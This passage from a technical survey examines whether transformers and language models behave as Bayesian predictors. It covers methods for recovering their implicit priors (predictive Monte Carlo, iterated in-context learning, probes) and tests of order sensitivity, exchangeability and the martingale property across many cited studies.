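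Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, prove the general result for exchangeable data in a few lines. Dividing de Finetti's formula for n + 1 observations by the formula for n gives

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(xₙ₊₁ | θ) dμ(θ | x₁, …, xₙ)

where θ is the hidden quantity and μ(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) its posterior. The argument about the loss doesn't need exchangeability. Whatever the two-step process, the total expected loss is lowest when the model's joint distribution equals that of the training strings, so the best model also reproduces the prior.

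A real network falls short of this best model, so we can know exactly which prior generated the training strings without knowing which prior the network has.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

In an infinite exchangeable sequence of digits, the hidden frequency is simply the long-run share of 1s. One long string generated by the model therefore amounts to one draw of p from its prior. Aswadi and colleagues use this fact to recover priors from transformers, with a procedure from Bayesian statistics called *predictive Monte Carlo*:

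1. Start from an empty prompt, containing only a marker for the start of the sequence.
2. Sample a token from the model's output probabilities, append it, and repeat until the string has N tokens.
3. Compute the hidden quantity from the string. For binary digits, this is the share of 1s.
4. Repeat the whole process R times and plot the R results as a histogram, which approximates the implicit prior.

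The same procedure gives the posterior instead of the prior when the prompt contains the data and the share of 1s is computed over the prompt and its continuation together. The procedure samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It doesn't require access to the weights, but it runs the model R × N times.

Aswadi and colleagues used this method to obtain the nearly flat prior and the close match to Beta(6,28) for their small two-layer coin-tossing transformer. They built each histogram from 1,000 continuations of 450 digits. Both histograms agree with the exact answers, so the network appears to have learned the prior and to update it by Bayes' rule.

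Continuations have to be long compared with the prompt. Beta(6,28) has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If an exact Bayesian predictor continued the prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros for only 32 digits, the histogram's standard deviation would be 4.6 points, because half of every string would be the same prompt. With a 450-digit continuation, it would be 6.2 points.

The same procedure works for other hidden quantities. For a regression task, the experimenter draws random inputs, has the model generate the outputs, and fits the coefficients by least squares. Aswadi and colleagues trained one transformer on only eight sets of coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. The prior they recovered was concentrated near those eight sets and did not resemble the normal distribution. For Markov chains, they estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions. The match was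 looser, perhaps because a chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) had already described long continuations as draws from a posterior. In its example, a clinician asks questions to assess a patient's mental state. Uncertainty about that state is then the same as uncertainty about the answers to all the questions not yet asked, and each simulated run of answers represents one possible patient.

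There is a cheaper route to the posterior. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, estimate it from how much the predictions move as the observed data come in. Let gₖ be the predicted probability of a 1 after k digits. Under their conditions, the posterior for p after n digits is approximately normal, with mean gₙ and variance V/n, where

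V = (1/n) Σ k²(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)²

If one more digit still changes the prediction a lot late in the sequence, V is large and the posterior is wide. The calculation takes about n runs of the model instead of hundreds of thousands. On a string of 200 digits, the result was close to the exact posterior. But the approximation is accurate only for long prompts, so it can't recover the prior itself.

### What a comparison of predictions can miss

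Most earlier studies of such transformers compared the model's predictions with those of a few candidate priors, but the prediction for the next digit depends only on the *mean* of the distribution over p. In Shalizi's example, a fair coin and a coin picked at random from two, with p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, therefore give the same first prediction. A histogram of long continuations would distinguish them, with one spike at 1/2 for the fair coin and spikes at 1/4 and 3/4 for the other.

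Aswadi and colleagues give an example of a regression with two coefficients, comparing a normal prior with a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which a coefficient is quite likely to be close to zero. After one observation, with both inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1, the two posteriors have the same mean, 0.5 for each coefficient. Both therefore predict an average output of 0 for the new inputs 1 and −1. But under the normal prior, outputs near 0 are the most probable, while under the spike-and-slab prior, most of the probability is in two clusters, one on each side of 0. Comparing only the average predictions would not reveal this difference.

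Comparing predictions after every possible prompt would reveal any difference between priors, but researchers can test only a sample of prompts, and they usually average the differences. In an experiment with urns containing balls of 12 colours, histograms showed a shift from one candidate posterior to another as the training data became more varied, but comparing predictions on the same 16-ball prompts did not show it.

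### When the histogram is a prior

Predictive Monte Carlo returns a histogram for any model, but the histogram is a prior in de Finetti's sense only if the sequences the model itself generates are exchangeable. If the hidden quantity is a table of transition probabilities, the sequences must instead be Markov exchangeable and keep returning to every state. Training on exchangeable data doesn't guarantee that the generated sequences are exchangeable, because the network only approximates the data's distribution.

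The rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), sharpened to a temperature of 0.5 as in the first section, is a simple case of failure. At the normal temperature the rule has a flat prior, and the chance that 450 digits are all the same is less than half a percent. At 0.5, about 54% of continuations repeat their first digit forever, and the others eventually settle on one digit too. As the continuations get longer, the histogram drifts towards two spikes, at 0 and 1, so the prior read off it depends on the length of the continuations.

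The drift is also visible from one step to the next. After a single 1, the sharpened rule gives an 80% probability that the next digit is a 1. Averaged over the possible values of that digit, the probability that the one after it is a 1 is 82%. In an exchangeable sequence, the two probabilities would be equal. Ye and Namkoong discuss this equality, which is the martingale property applied to one step, as a weaker requirement than exchangeability.

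Plotting the histogram for several continuation lengths is therefore sensible. Some change is normal at short lengths, but the histogram should settle as the continuations get longer.

A stable histogram can still mislead. Under the repeating-digits prior of the worked example, about half the digits in any long string are 1s, so the histogram has a single spike at 1/2, as it does for a fair coin. The difference would show up only in statistics other than frequencies, such as transition counts.

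Conditions weaker than exchangeability are enough for the histogram to settle. According to Fortini and colleagues, the martingale property guarantees that a sequence becomes exchangeable in the long run. They also derive a still weaker condition, and a small coin-tossing transformer appears consistent with it. Under these weaker conditions, the histogram describes where the model's continuations end up, but the model's early predictions need not be Bayesian updates of it.

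When a recovered distribution matches no known reference, the cause is hard to identify. On regression prompts unlike those in training, the distribution that Aswadi and colleagues recovered matched neither of their candidates. Either the network's posterior differed from both, or its sequences violated the method's conditions and the recovered distribution was not a posterior. They could not tell which, and they leave open whether the method works for large language models.

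### Iterated in-context learning

An older method can recover a language model's prior using only the model's answers to questions. Researchers in psychology had used it to recover the priors of human participants, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted it for language models in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

To recover GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, researchers gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and repeated the question for a man of that age. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each, at temperature 1.

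Let h be the lifespan and d the age. Suppose h is a draw from the model's prior p(h). The program draws d given h, so the pair has the joint distribution p(d | h)p(h). If the model then replaces h with a sample from its posterior p(h | d), the new pair has the same joint distribution, and the new h is again a draw from the prior. The prior is therefore a *stationary distribution* of this Markov chain, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. Under mild conditions, the chain approaches it from any starting value. This procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling.

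The argument assumes that the model's answers are random samples from its posterior rather than best guesses, and that its assumed process for how ages arise from lifespans matches the program's.

Zhu and Griffiths tried the method on six everyday quantities, including film takings and cake baking times. The peaks of GPT-4's priors matched those of human participants. The shapes differed most for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more realistically. The method also produced median dates for events that language models often decline to predict: 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

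In another experiment they recovered a prior over the strength of causes and compared it with separate causal judgements by GPT-4. For causes that produce an effect, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with those judgements, and one with a flat prior at 0.85. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. This is only weak evidence that the chains had found the prior GPT-4 was using.

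In the coin experiment, each round gave GPT-4 the outcome of ten tosses and asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100. The program then simulated ten new tosses at the predicted rate for the next round. The recovered prior was U-shaped, with most of its weight on coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails. Experiments on people had found the same shape.

### A U shape without a prior

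Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that simple arithmetic can produce the U-shaped distribution. Suppose a model scales up what it has seen, so that 7 heads in 10 tosses always becomes 70 in 100. Eventually ten tosses come up all heads or all tails, and the chain then stays there. If it starts at 30% heads, it ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails otherwise. The final distribution reflects the starting value and contains no information about a prior.

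Cui and Yu propose testing whether the final distribution changes when the chains start from different values. It changed for GPT-4o-mini, roughly as the scaling rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution regardless of the start, and none of these distributions was U-shaped. The two Claude models produced humps centred on 1/2, while Llama favoured low frequencies. GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Lifespan chains converged to similar distributions from every start in all the models. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so the reason for its U-shaped distribution is still unknown.

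Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model's chains can end in the same distribution from every start even if that distribution isn't its prior. GPT-4o's chains always ended in the same place, but Cui and Yu don't believe its prior is that every coin lands heads. Chains from a model that has a flat prior and always outputs its posterior mean, which is 100(r + 1)/12 heads after r heads in ten, also end in the same distribution from every start. That distribution is a hump centred on 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with 29 for the flat prior. The Claude models' humps could have arisen this way, in which case their priors are flatter than the chains suggest.

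*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) extends the approach with a similar chain in which language models resample variables, and warns that the chain may need many rounds to converge. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) instead tracks how models' predictions change as coin flips are added to the prompt. The models started with biased priors and tended to disregard instructions about the coin's bias, but they updated on the flips much as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their error came from the prior.

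Asking a model to state its prior is less reliable. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient of a linear model, for five medical prediction tasks. They also had it predict outcomes for random inputs without any example data, and fitted coefficients to those predictions. The two priors differed on all five tasks, by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). The prior behind the predictions was often centred near zero, as if the model were not using what it could write down about the disease. The stated priors generally improved the accuracy of an ordinary Bayesian model, but they are not a reliable guide to how GPT-3.5-turbo itself will predict.

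Capstick and colleagues also tested whether predictions follow Bayes' rule when the prompt includes example data. The predictions did for diabetes but not for heart disease, so the good updating seen on coin flips evidently doesn't carry over to every task.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers look for priors and posteriors in a model's weights and activations instead of its outputs. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a direction in the output weights of language models that encodes how common each token is in the training text. The alignment of the model's internal state with this direction before a prediction measures how heavily the prediction relies on those frequencies. Reducing this reliance improved the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. However, this prior is over single tokens, not over a hidden quantity behind a whole data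 set.

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues look for such a hidden quantity in ordinary text. A document's topic, unlike its exact meaning, depends little on word order, so they used a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and treats its words as exchangeable. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple function that estimates the mixture from a language model's internal representation of the document.

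On Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, the probe identified the main topic correctly for 88.5% of documents using GPT-2-large and 58.1% using an untrained GPT-2, so a good part of the accuracy doesn't depend on training the language model. On newsgroup posts, accuracy was 62.9% with the best model and 27.3% with the untrained one. In another control, on artificial documents, probes did well only when the transformer had been trained on documents from the same topic model, which suggests that the transformer, not the probe, had learned the topics.

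This kind of probe recovers an estimate for one document, which is closer to a posterior than to a prior. The researcher also has to know in advance which hidden quantity to look for, and here another model produced the topics treated as correct.

In a follow-up, *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) argue that a network has to store a *sufficient statistic* to predict exchangeable data. This is a summary that contains everything in the data relevant to the hidden quantity, such as the number of tosses and the number of heads for a coin. They trained small transformers on several kinds of exchangeable sequence and recovered these summaries with probes, even for data generated from a different prior. From the internal state after the tenth value of a sequence, a probe could recover the summary of all ten values and the tenth value itself, but recovered the first nine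 values poorly.

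## Testing whether the order of observations matters

To infer a prior from a model's long continuations, we need to know whether the model is exchangeable. The easiest check is to shuffle the observations in a prompt and see whether the next prediction changes. The most demanding is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to whole sequences in different orders, which tests exchangeability directly. We can also test the martingale property, which requires only samples from the model. A model can pass the shuffling test but fail the martingale test, or the reverse.

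### Shuffling the prompt

Take a prompt with n observations and put them in K random orders. Let qₖ be the probability that the model gives to some next observation under order k, and q̄ the average of these. The variance

V = (1/K) Σ (qₖ − q̄)²

is zero if the prediction ignores order.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) computes this variance over 50 shuffles for models fine-tuned to predict the choices of participants in psychology experiments. The variance was close to zero in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects and the order of earlier triplets carries no information. In another experiment, people choose between money now and money later. The predictions there changed with the order, as they should, because each offer depends on the previous answer.

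The shuffle must change only the order of the observations. Leon Chlon and colleagues point out in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* that it is easy to break this rule by shuffling a whole string of 100 digits and reading the prediction after the 20th. The number of 1s in the first 20 digits then changes from one shuffle to the next, so even an exact Bayesian would change its prediction. They therefore shuffled only the digits before the prediction, which keeps the counts fixed.

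For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the variance was 0.010 after 20 digits and 0.0024 after 200, or standard deviations of 10 and 5 percentage points. Under a flat prior, the posterior for the coin's frequency has a standard deviation of at most 10.4 points after 20 digits and 3.5 after 200. The arbitrary order of the digits thus moved the prediction about as much as an exact Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about the coin. On simple classification tasks with eight labelled examples, the order of the examples produced standard deviations of roughly 13 and 19 points.

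If a model returns only sampled answers, two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that handle images as well as text, corrects for this by measuring how often the answer flips across six orderings and subtracting how often it flips when the same ordering is repeated.

Some order effects are tiny. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a transformer trained on synthetic tasks, using ten orderings of each of 60 test cases. The average divergence between the predictions for two orderings was 0.0002, compared with 0.005 between the model's predictions and the exact answer. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which uses text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation of the loss across orderings was about 11% of the mean loss.

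Order effects can be far larger when a model has to combine thousands of observations. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen recent language models 2,000 short texts at a time, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, and asked which label was more common. The prompt did not include the labels, but they were easy to infer from each text. The same texts appeared in seven arrangements. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements, and for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick it differed by about 90.

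Comparing each model's best and worst of seven arrangements exaggerates the effect of order, since each arrangement had only about 30 runs per model. A model with a 65% chance of being right in every arrangement would still show a gap of a little over 20 points. The reported gaps are well above that, and they follow a pattern across models. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and over half did worst when it was in the middle.

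The model's answers may depend on the order of the texts because it skips most of them, rather than because it has an odd prior. Skipping most of the data would cause this dependence under any prior. In 72% of 222 wrong answers for which the model's reasoning was available, the reasoning mainly mentioned texts from the beginning, usually stopping within the first 200.

### Comparing whole sequences

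The shuffling test misses some failures. The sharpened rule from the first section, which is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) at a temperature of 0.5, passes the test even though it assigns different probabilities to 110 and 101.

To detect this, one adds up the one-step log probabilities along each ordering and compares the totals. A natural statistic is the difference between the largest and the smallest total:

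D = max log P(ordering) − min log P(ordering)

An exchangeable model has D = 0. A string of 20 digits with ten 1s has 184,756 orderings, so in practice a tester has to sample them.

There is also a cheaper check, because swaps of neighbouring observations can produce any reordering. For two observations a and b that follow a past x, four one-step probabilities are enough:

R = P(a | x) · P(b | x, a) / [P(b | x) · P(a | x, b)]

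If R is 1, a and b are equally probable in either order. Suppose the past is a single 1, a is 1 and b is 0. The ordinary rule gives (2/3 · 1/4)/(1/3 · 1/2) = 1, while the sharpened rule gives (0.8 · 0.1)/(0.2 · 0.5) = 0.8. Fortini and Petrone's full condition for exchangeability is that R is 1 after every possible past and that the rule passes the shuffling test.

### The martingale property

Suppose a model has seen the digits x. One can read off its probability that the next digit is a 1. Alternatively, one can let the model generate a digit, append it to the prompt, read off the probability that the following digit is a 1, and average over the generated digit. The martingale property requires the two answers to agree:

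P(1 | x) = P(1 | x) · P(1 | x, 1) + P(0 | x) · P(1 | x, 0)

It requires the same agreement however many digits the model generates first. For the ordinary rule after a single 1, the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3. For the sharpened rule, the two sides are 80% and 82%, as the previous section noted. The model generates the digit itself, so the digit contains no information about the coin and should not change the prediction on average.

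Every exchangeable model has this property. The right side of the equation is the probability of a 1 two places ahead, before the digit in between is known. In an exchangeable sequence, swapping the next two digits doesn't change any probability, so a 1 is just as likely two places ahead as one place ahead.

A model can satisfy the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, a model could give the first digit a probability of 1/2 of being a 1, and give every later digit a probability of 3/4 of matching the first. After the first digit, the predicted probability of a 1 is either 3/4 or 1/4, which averages to 1/2, and later digits never change it. The martingale property therefore holds exactly. But 110 has probability 1/2 · 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/32, while 011 has probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/32. Shuffling the prompt reveals that order matters, because the predicted probability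 of a 1 is 3/4 after 110 and 1/4 after 011.

| Rule | Shuffled prompts | Whole sequences | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same rule, sharpened | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Learn only from the first digit | Fail | Fail | Pass |

For binary data, a model that passes both the shuffling test and the martingale test in every case is exchangeable. The probability of a 1 in the next place is P(11) + P(10), and in the place after it is P(11) + P(01). If these are equal, then P(10) = P(01), which is the condition R = 1. With three or more outcomes, a model can pass both tests without being exchangeable. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/3 to each of the sequences abbb…, bccc… and caaa…. Its predictions depend only on how often each letter has appeared, and they never shift on average, but "ab" has probability 1/3 and "ba" has probability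 0.

### The 2024 tests on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the martingale test to language models. Its motivating example is a trial in which 50 patients take a company's headache drug and 50 take ibuprofen. After observing 50 of the 100 patients, the company wants to know whether to stop early. It gives a language model the results so far, has it generate the remaining 50 patients, and averages over many such simulations. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last. The paper calls it an "introspective hallucination" when simulation changes the forecast without any new data.

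They ran three synthetic experiments, each with data from a known distribution. The first used coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1. The second used draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third used patient records written in words, where 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a disease. The prompts stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

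After n observations, each model generated many continuations of length m, usually 200 of them. Two statistics measured drift:

- T₁ is the average of some function g over the first half of the continuations minus its average over the second half. For coin tosses, g is the digit itself. For normal draws, it is either the value or its square.
- T₂ is the average of zᵢ(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ), where zᵢ is the i-th generated value. For coin tosses, it compares how often a 1 comes right after another 1 with how often a 1 comes k places after one.

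T₁ and T₂ should both be close to zero. T₂ can detect problems that T₁ misses. Under the repeating-digits prior of the worked example, each position holds a 1 half the time, so T₁ is zero on average. But a 1 follows another 1 immediately with probability 3/4, and two places later with probability 5/8, so T₂ is about 1/16 for k = 2. To decide what counts as close to zero, Falck and colleagues ran the same sampling procedure with an exact Bayesian predictor and used the range of its results.

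On coin tosses, most models stayed within that range when the continuations were half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations became frequent when the continuations were twice as long. On normal draws, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and on patient records both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

The drift on long continuations is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the paper notes, a model that occasionally loses track of the task has more chances to do so on a longer path. If it slips with a probability of 1% at each step, 22% of paths contain a slip after 25 steps and 63% do after 100, the two continuation lengths used after 50 tosses. Such slips make long simulations unreliable, which should worry the drug company. But they reveal less about how the model learns from the data in its prompt, so the failures on short continuations matter more.

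Later training may also play a part. The larger GPT-3 did better on coin tosses than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. OpenAI had trained the last two to follow instructions. All these models are now several generations old.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do falsify the exact version of the hypothesis, but a trained network only approximates a Bayesian predictor, so it would fail any exact test given enough samples. It is more useful to ask how large the deviations are and what problems they cause.

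### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Order effects undermine the distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the hidden quantity being estimated, and it shrinks as data arrive. *Aleatoric* uncertainty would remain even if that quantity were known. In a drug trial, recruiting more patients reduces only the epistemic part. Reducing the aleatoric part requires a different kind of information about each patient, such as the result of a genetic test.

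For coin tosses, let p be the hidden frequency and m its mean given the data. The variance of the next digit splits exactly:

m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) is the reducible part of the variance, and E[p(1 − p)] is the irreducible part. For a fair coin, the total variance is 1/4 and none of it is reducible. For Shalizi's randomly picked coin (25% or 75% heads), the total is also 1/4, but 1/16 is reducible and 3/16 is not.

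A tester can't separate the two parts from the next prediction alone, but can do so by simulating sequences. In an exchangeable sequence, Var(p) equals the covariance between any two future digits, because the digits are independent given p. The tester can therefore estimate Var(p) by generating many continuations and computing the covariance between the digits at any two positions.

If the sequence isn't exchangeable, the choice of which observations to compare can matter a great deal. Under the repeating-digits prior, the covariance is 1/8 for neighbouring digits, 1/16 for digits two places apart, and close to zero for digits far apart. The reducible share of the uncertainty is then 50%, 25% or almost nothing. A company deciding whether to recruit more patients could get any of these figures from the same model.

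Falck and colleagues show that the martingale property is enough to split uncertainty into epistemic and irreducible parts, even without full exchangeability. Predictions then converge along each continuation, and the spread of their limits is the epistemic uncertainty. However, the split may not be sensible. Under the rule that learns only from the first digit, all uncertainty after that digit counts as irreducible, even though further tosses of a real coin would still provide information about its bias.

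They also checked whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the rate expected of a Bayesian. They estimated the coin's frequency from each continuation and measured the interquartile range of the estimates, which for a Bayesian falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The range fell more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

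Order effects add error beyond the uncertainty that an exact Bayesian predictor would have. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) split a model's expected squared error on regression tasks into two terms. The first, the posterior variance, is the same for every model and shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The second, the "Bayes gap", is the model's distance from the exact Bayesian predictor. Since that predictor ignores the order of independent examples, any order effect is part of the gap. They prove that pretraining shrinks the gap, but only for transformers that give every example equal attention weight and therefore ignore order by design.

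### Are models Bayesian on average?

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail these tests but dispute what the failures imply. A transformer normally receives a signal for each token's position, so its predictions can vary with the order of observations even when the order carries no information. Chlon and colleagues therefore argue for testing whether the model is Bayesian on average over all orderings of the same observations. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, similarly treats order effects as "algorithmic deviations" from an ideal Bayesian predictor.

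It is reasonable to call a model approximately Bayesian if its predictions scatter a little around the right answer. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the model's predictions, averaged over orderings, are close to those of a Bayesian. Showing that the averaged predictions are insensitive to order is not enough, because averaging has this effect on any predictor, including a bad one. The sharpened rule, for example, is unchanged by averaging over orderings, and it still fails the martingale test.

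For GPT-4o-mini, the main evidence in the paper is a "proxy gap" on strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The gap is the average of

|log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₂)|

It fell from 0.74 for strings of 10 digits to 0.26 for strings of 50. The formula measures how much one more digit changes the prediction and involves no reordering. A Bayesian's prediction also changes after seeing another digit.

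The gap of an exact Bayesian with a flat prior is easy to work out. Suppose a balanced string of 10 digits ends in a 1. The first nine digits then contain four 1s, so the prediction for the last digit is 5/11. One digit earlier, it was 4/10 if the ninth digit was a 1, which has probability 4/9, and 5/10 otherwise. The average gap is

(4/9) · log(50/44) + (5/9) · log(11/10) ≈ 0.11

The same calculation for 50 digits gives 0.02, so GPT-4o-mini's gap is about 7 times the Bayesian one at 10 digits and 13 times at 50. The ratio may not have grown, since the 95% confidence intervals for the model's gap are wide (0.40 to 1.17 at 10 digits and 0.19 to 0.33 at 50). But the fall in the model's gap from 0.74 to 0.26 doesn't show that it is approaching Bayesian behaviour, because the Bayesian gap falls proportionally faster. The flat prior doesn't explain the difference either, since no symmetric Beta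 prior gives a gap above 0.15 at 10 digits.

Chlon and colleagues report that the proxy gap tracks a true measure of order sensitivity in a controlled setting. The proxy may therefore be useful for comparing prompts, but the baseline for judging the size of the gap is the Bayesian value, not zero.

### The compression bound

The theoretical argument concerns compression. A predictor that gives a string the probability P can encode it in about −log₂ P bits. If the coin's frequency p were known, n tosses would take nH(p) bits on average, where H(p) is the entropy of one toss. A Bayesian with a smooth prior has to learn p from the tosses and needs about ½ log₂ n extra bits. The theorem bounds a transformer's extra code length, averaged over orderings, by a term of order √(n log n).

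That is a much weaker guarantee. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound allows 39 extra bits for 200 tosses and 365 for 10,000, compared with about 4 and 7, respectively, for the Bayesian. A Bayesian's error in estimating p shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), but a predictor whose error shrinks only as n^(−1/4) would also satisfy the bound. Such a predictor would need roughly 10,000 tosses to be as accurate as the Bayesian is after 100. The proof also assumes that the network's prediction is close to the observed frequency, which is most of what one would want to prove.

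The measurements are stronger than the theorem. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses, with hidden frequencies drawn from a Beta(½,½) prior. On strings of 200 digits, the networks' log loss, averaged over orderings, was 0.0017 to 0.0022 bits per digit higher than that of an exact Bayesian predictor using the same prior, or less than half a bit for the whole string. These networks are close to Bayesian on average. But they were trained only on coin tosses from this one prior, unlike GPT-4o-mini.

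### Removing the position signal

The researchers used the same networks to test whether position signals cause the order effects. They trained five four-layer versions, four with different position encodings and one with none, and then shuffled 20 digits. With a position encoding, the variance of the prediction across shuffles was between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. Without one, it was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

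The zero result follows from the design. The networks make their prediction from a special token that pools the whole prompt, and the paper describes this readout as insensitive to order when there is no position encoding. In a four-layer network, that is possible only if the digits can attend to one another in both directions. Ordinary language models have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A deep network can get information about order from the mask alone, so removing the position encoding from such a model might not make it insensitive to order.

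The effects in the other four networks were also minute, with standard deviations of at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with 10 for GPT-4o-mini on strings of the same length. A position encoding evidently lets a network's predictions depend on order, but a network trained on shuffled data can learn to mostly ignore order. The presence of position encodings therefore can't by itself explain why GPT-4o-mini's predictions vary so much more.

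The compression figures compare whole sequences, since a string's code length is the negative logarithm of its probability. For the network without position encodings, the extra code length was 0.0022 bits per digit on average over orderings and 0.0081 for the worst ordering. If the worst case refers to orderings of the same string, as the paper's wording suggests, the difference is 1.2 bits over 200 digits, which makes the worst ordering less than half as probable as a typical one. So this network, like the sharpened rule, passes the shuffling test perfectly but still isn't exchangeable. The difference between the average and the worst ordering was smaller in three of the four networks with position encodings.

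Chlon and colleagues are right that failing on one ordering doesn't prove that a model learns badly. But their data are evidence against position encodings being the only obstacle to exchangeability, and don't establish that GPT-4o-mini is Bayesian on average.

### Tests on newer models

*BayesBench* (2026) reports worse updating on coin tosses than *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* did. It gave models up to 100 tosses of coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads and compared their predictions with those of a Bayesian with a flat prior. Predictions moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and those of larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%. This overconfidence resembles the sharpened rule, and averaging over orderings would not remove it.

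Kim and colleagues ran the martingale test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. They measured the distance between the model's distribution over the next answer and its average distribution over the answer k steps later. On a commonsense question, Llama's distribution drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They interpret the drift as a warm-up period, after which the model may have a coherent belief.

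Settling is weak evidence of coherence, as they acknowledge, because a process that locks on to one answer, as the sharpened rule does, also stops drifting. On the commonsense benchmark, the answers Llama settled on in these long runs were 50% accurate, compared with 78% when it answered each question once. Accuracy recovered when the prompt included a few answers that the model had given independently.

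In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive set of tests. They trained small transformers on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The prompt lists past choices and payouts, and the network predicts which machine is best. A Bayesian needs to know only how often the player tried each machine and how much each machine paid in total.

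The researchers changed the prompts in two ways that preserve these totals. They either sorted the records by payout or replaced each machine's payouts with different ones that had the same sum. They did not compare random orders, because the average difference in predictions between two random orders is zero however sensitive the network is to order. Across 5,000 simulated problems per test, both changes shifted the predictions in every setting, often with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. These p-values establish that the predictions shifted but don't measure the size of the shift. Some networks chose machines almost as well as Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one.

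They then built versions that ignore order by design. Sorting no longer had any effect, but replacing the payouts still did, and the only version on which the martingale test could be run still failed it. They conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main reason for the violations.

The result with replaced payouts supports this conclusion, although the new payouts were more spread out than those in training, which may have affected the networks' predictions. The martingale result does not support it, because even an exact Bayesian would fail this version of the test. The network learns to predict the best machine together with that machine's payout, and the test adds this pair to the prompt as if it were an ordinary record.

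Suppose, for example, that two machines each pay 0 or 1, with a flat prior on each machine's unknown probability of paying 1, and that machine A has paid 1 once. A Bayesian gives A a 2/3 chance of being the better machine. Now suppose the Bayesian samples from the posterior which machine is better and what that machine pays, then updates on the pair as if it were an ordinary record. Averaged over these draws, the chance that A is better drops from 66.7% to 65.3%, because the ordinary update ignores that a machine known to be the better one pays more on average.

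A third kind of network in the study avoids the problem because it learns to predict the next choice and payout in the record. It still failed all but two of its martingale tests, so its predictions do drift. But its training method requires a causal mask, so the researchers had no version that ignores order and could not test whether removing order sensitivity would stop the drift.

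## Testing whether names and labels matter

Moving an option in a multiple-choice question usually changes its letter too. A model that often answers D may be favouring the letter or the last position. It may also be answering correctly, since D is the right answer more often in some tests than in others. To test whether a model is symmetric under relabelling, we therefore first have to separate these explanations.

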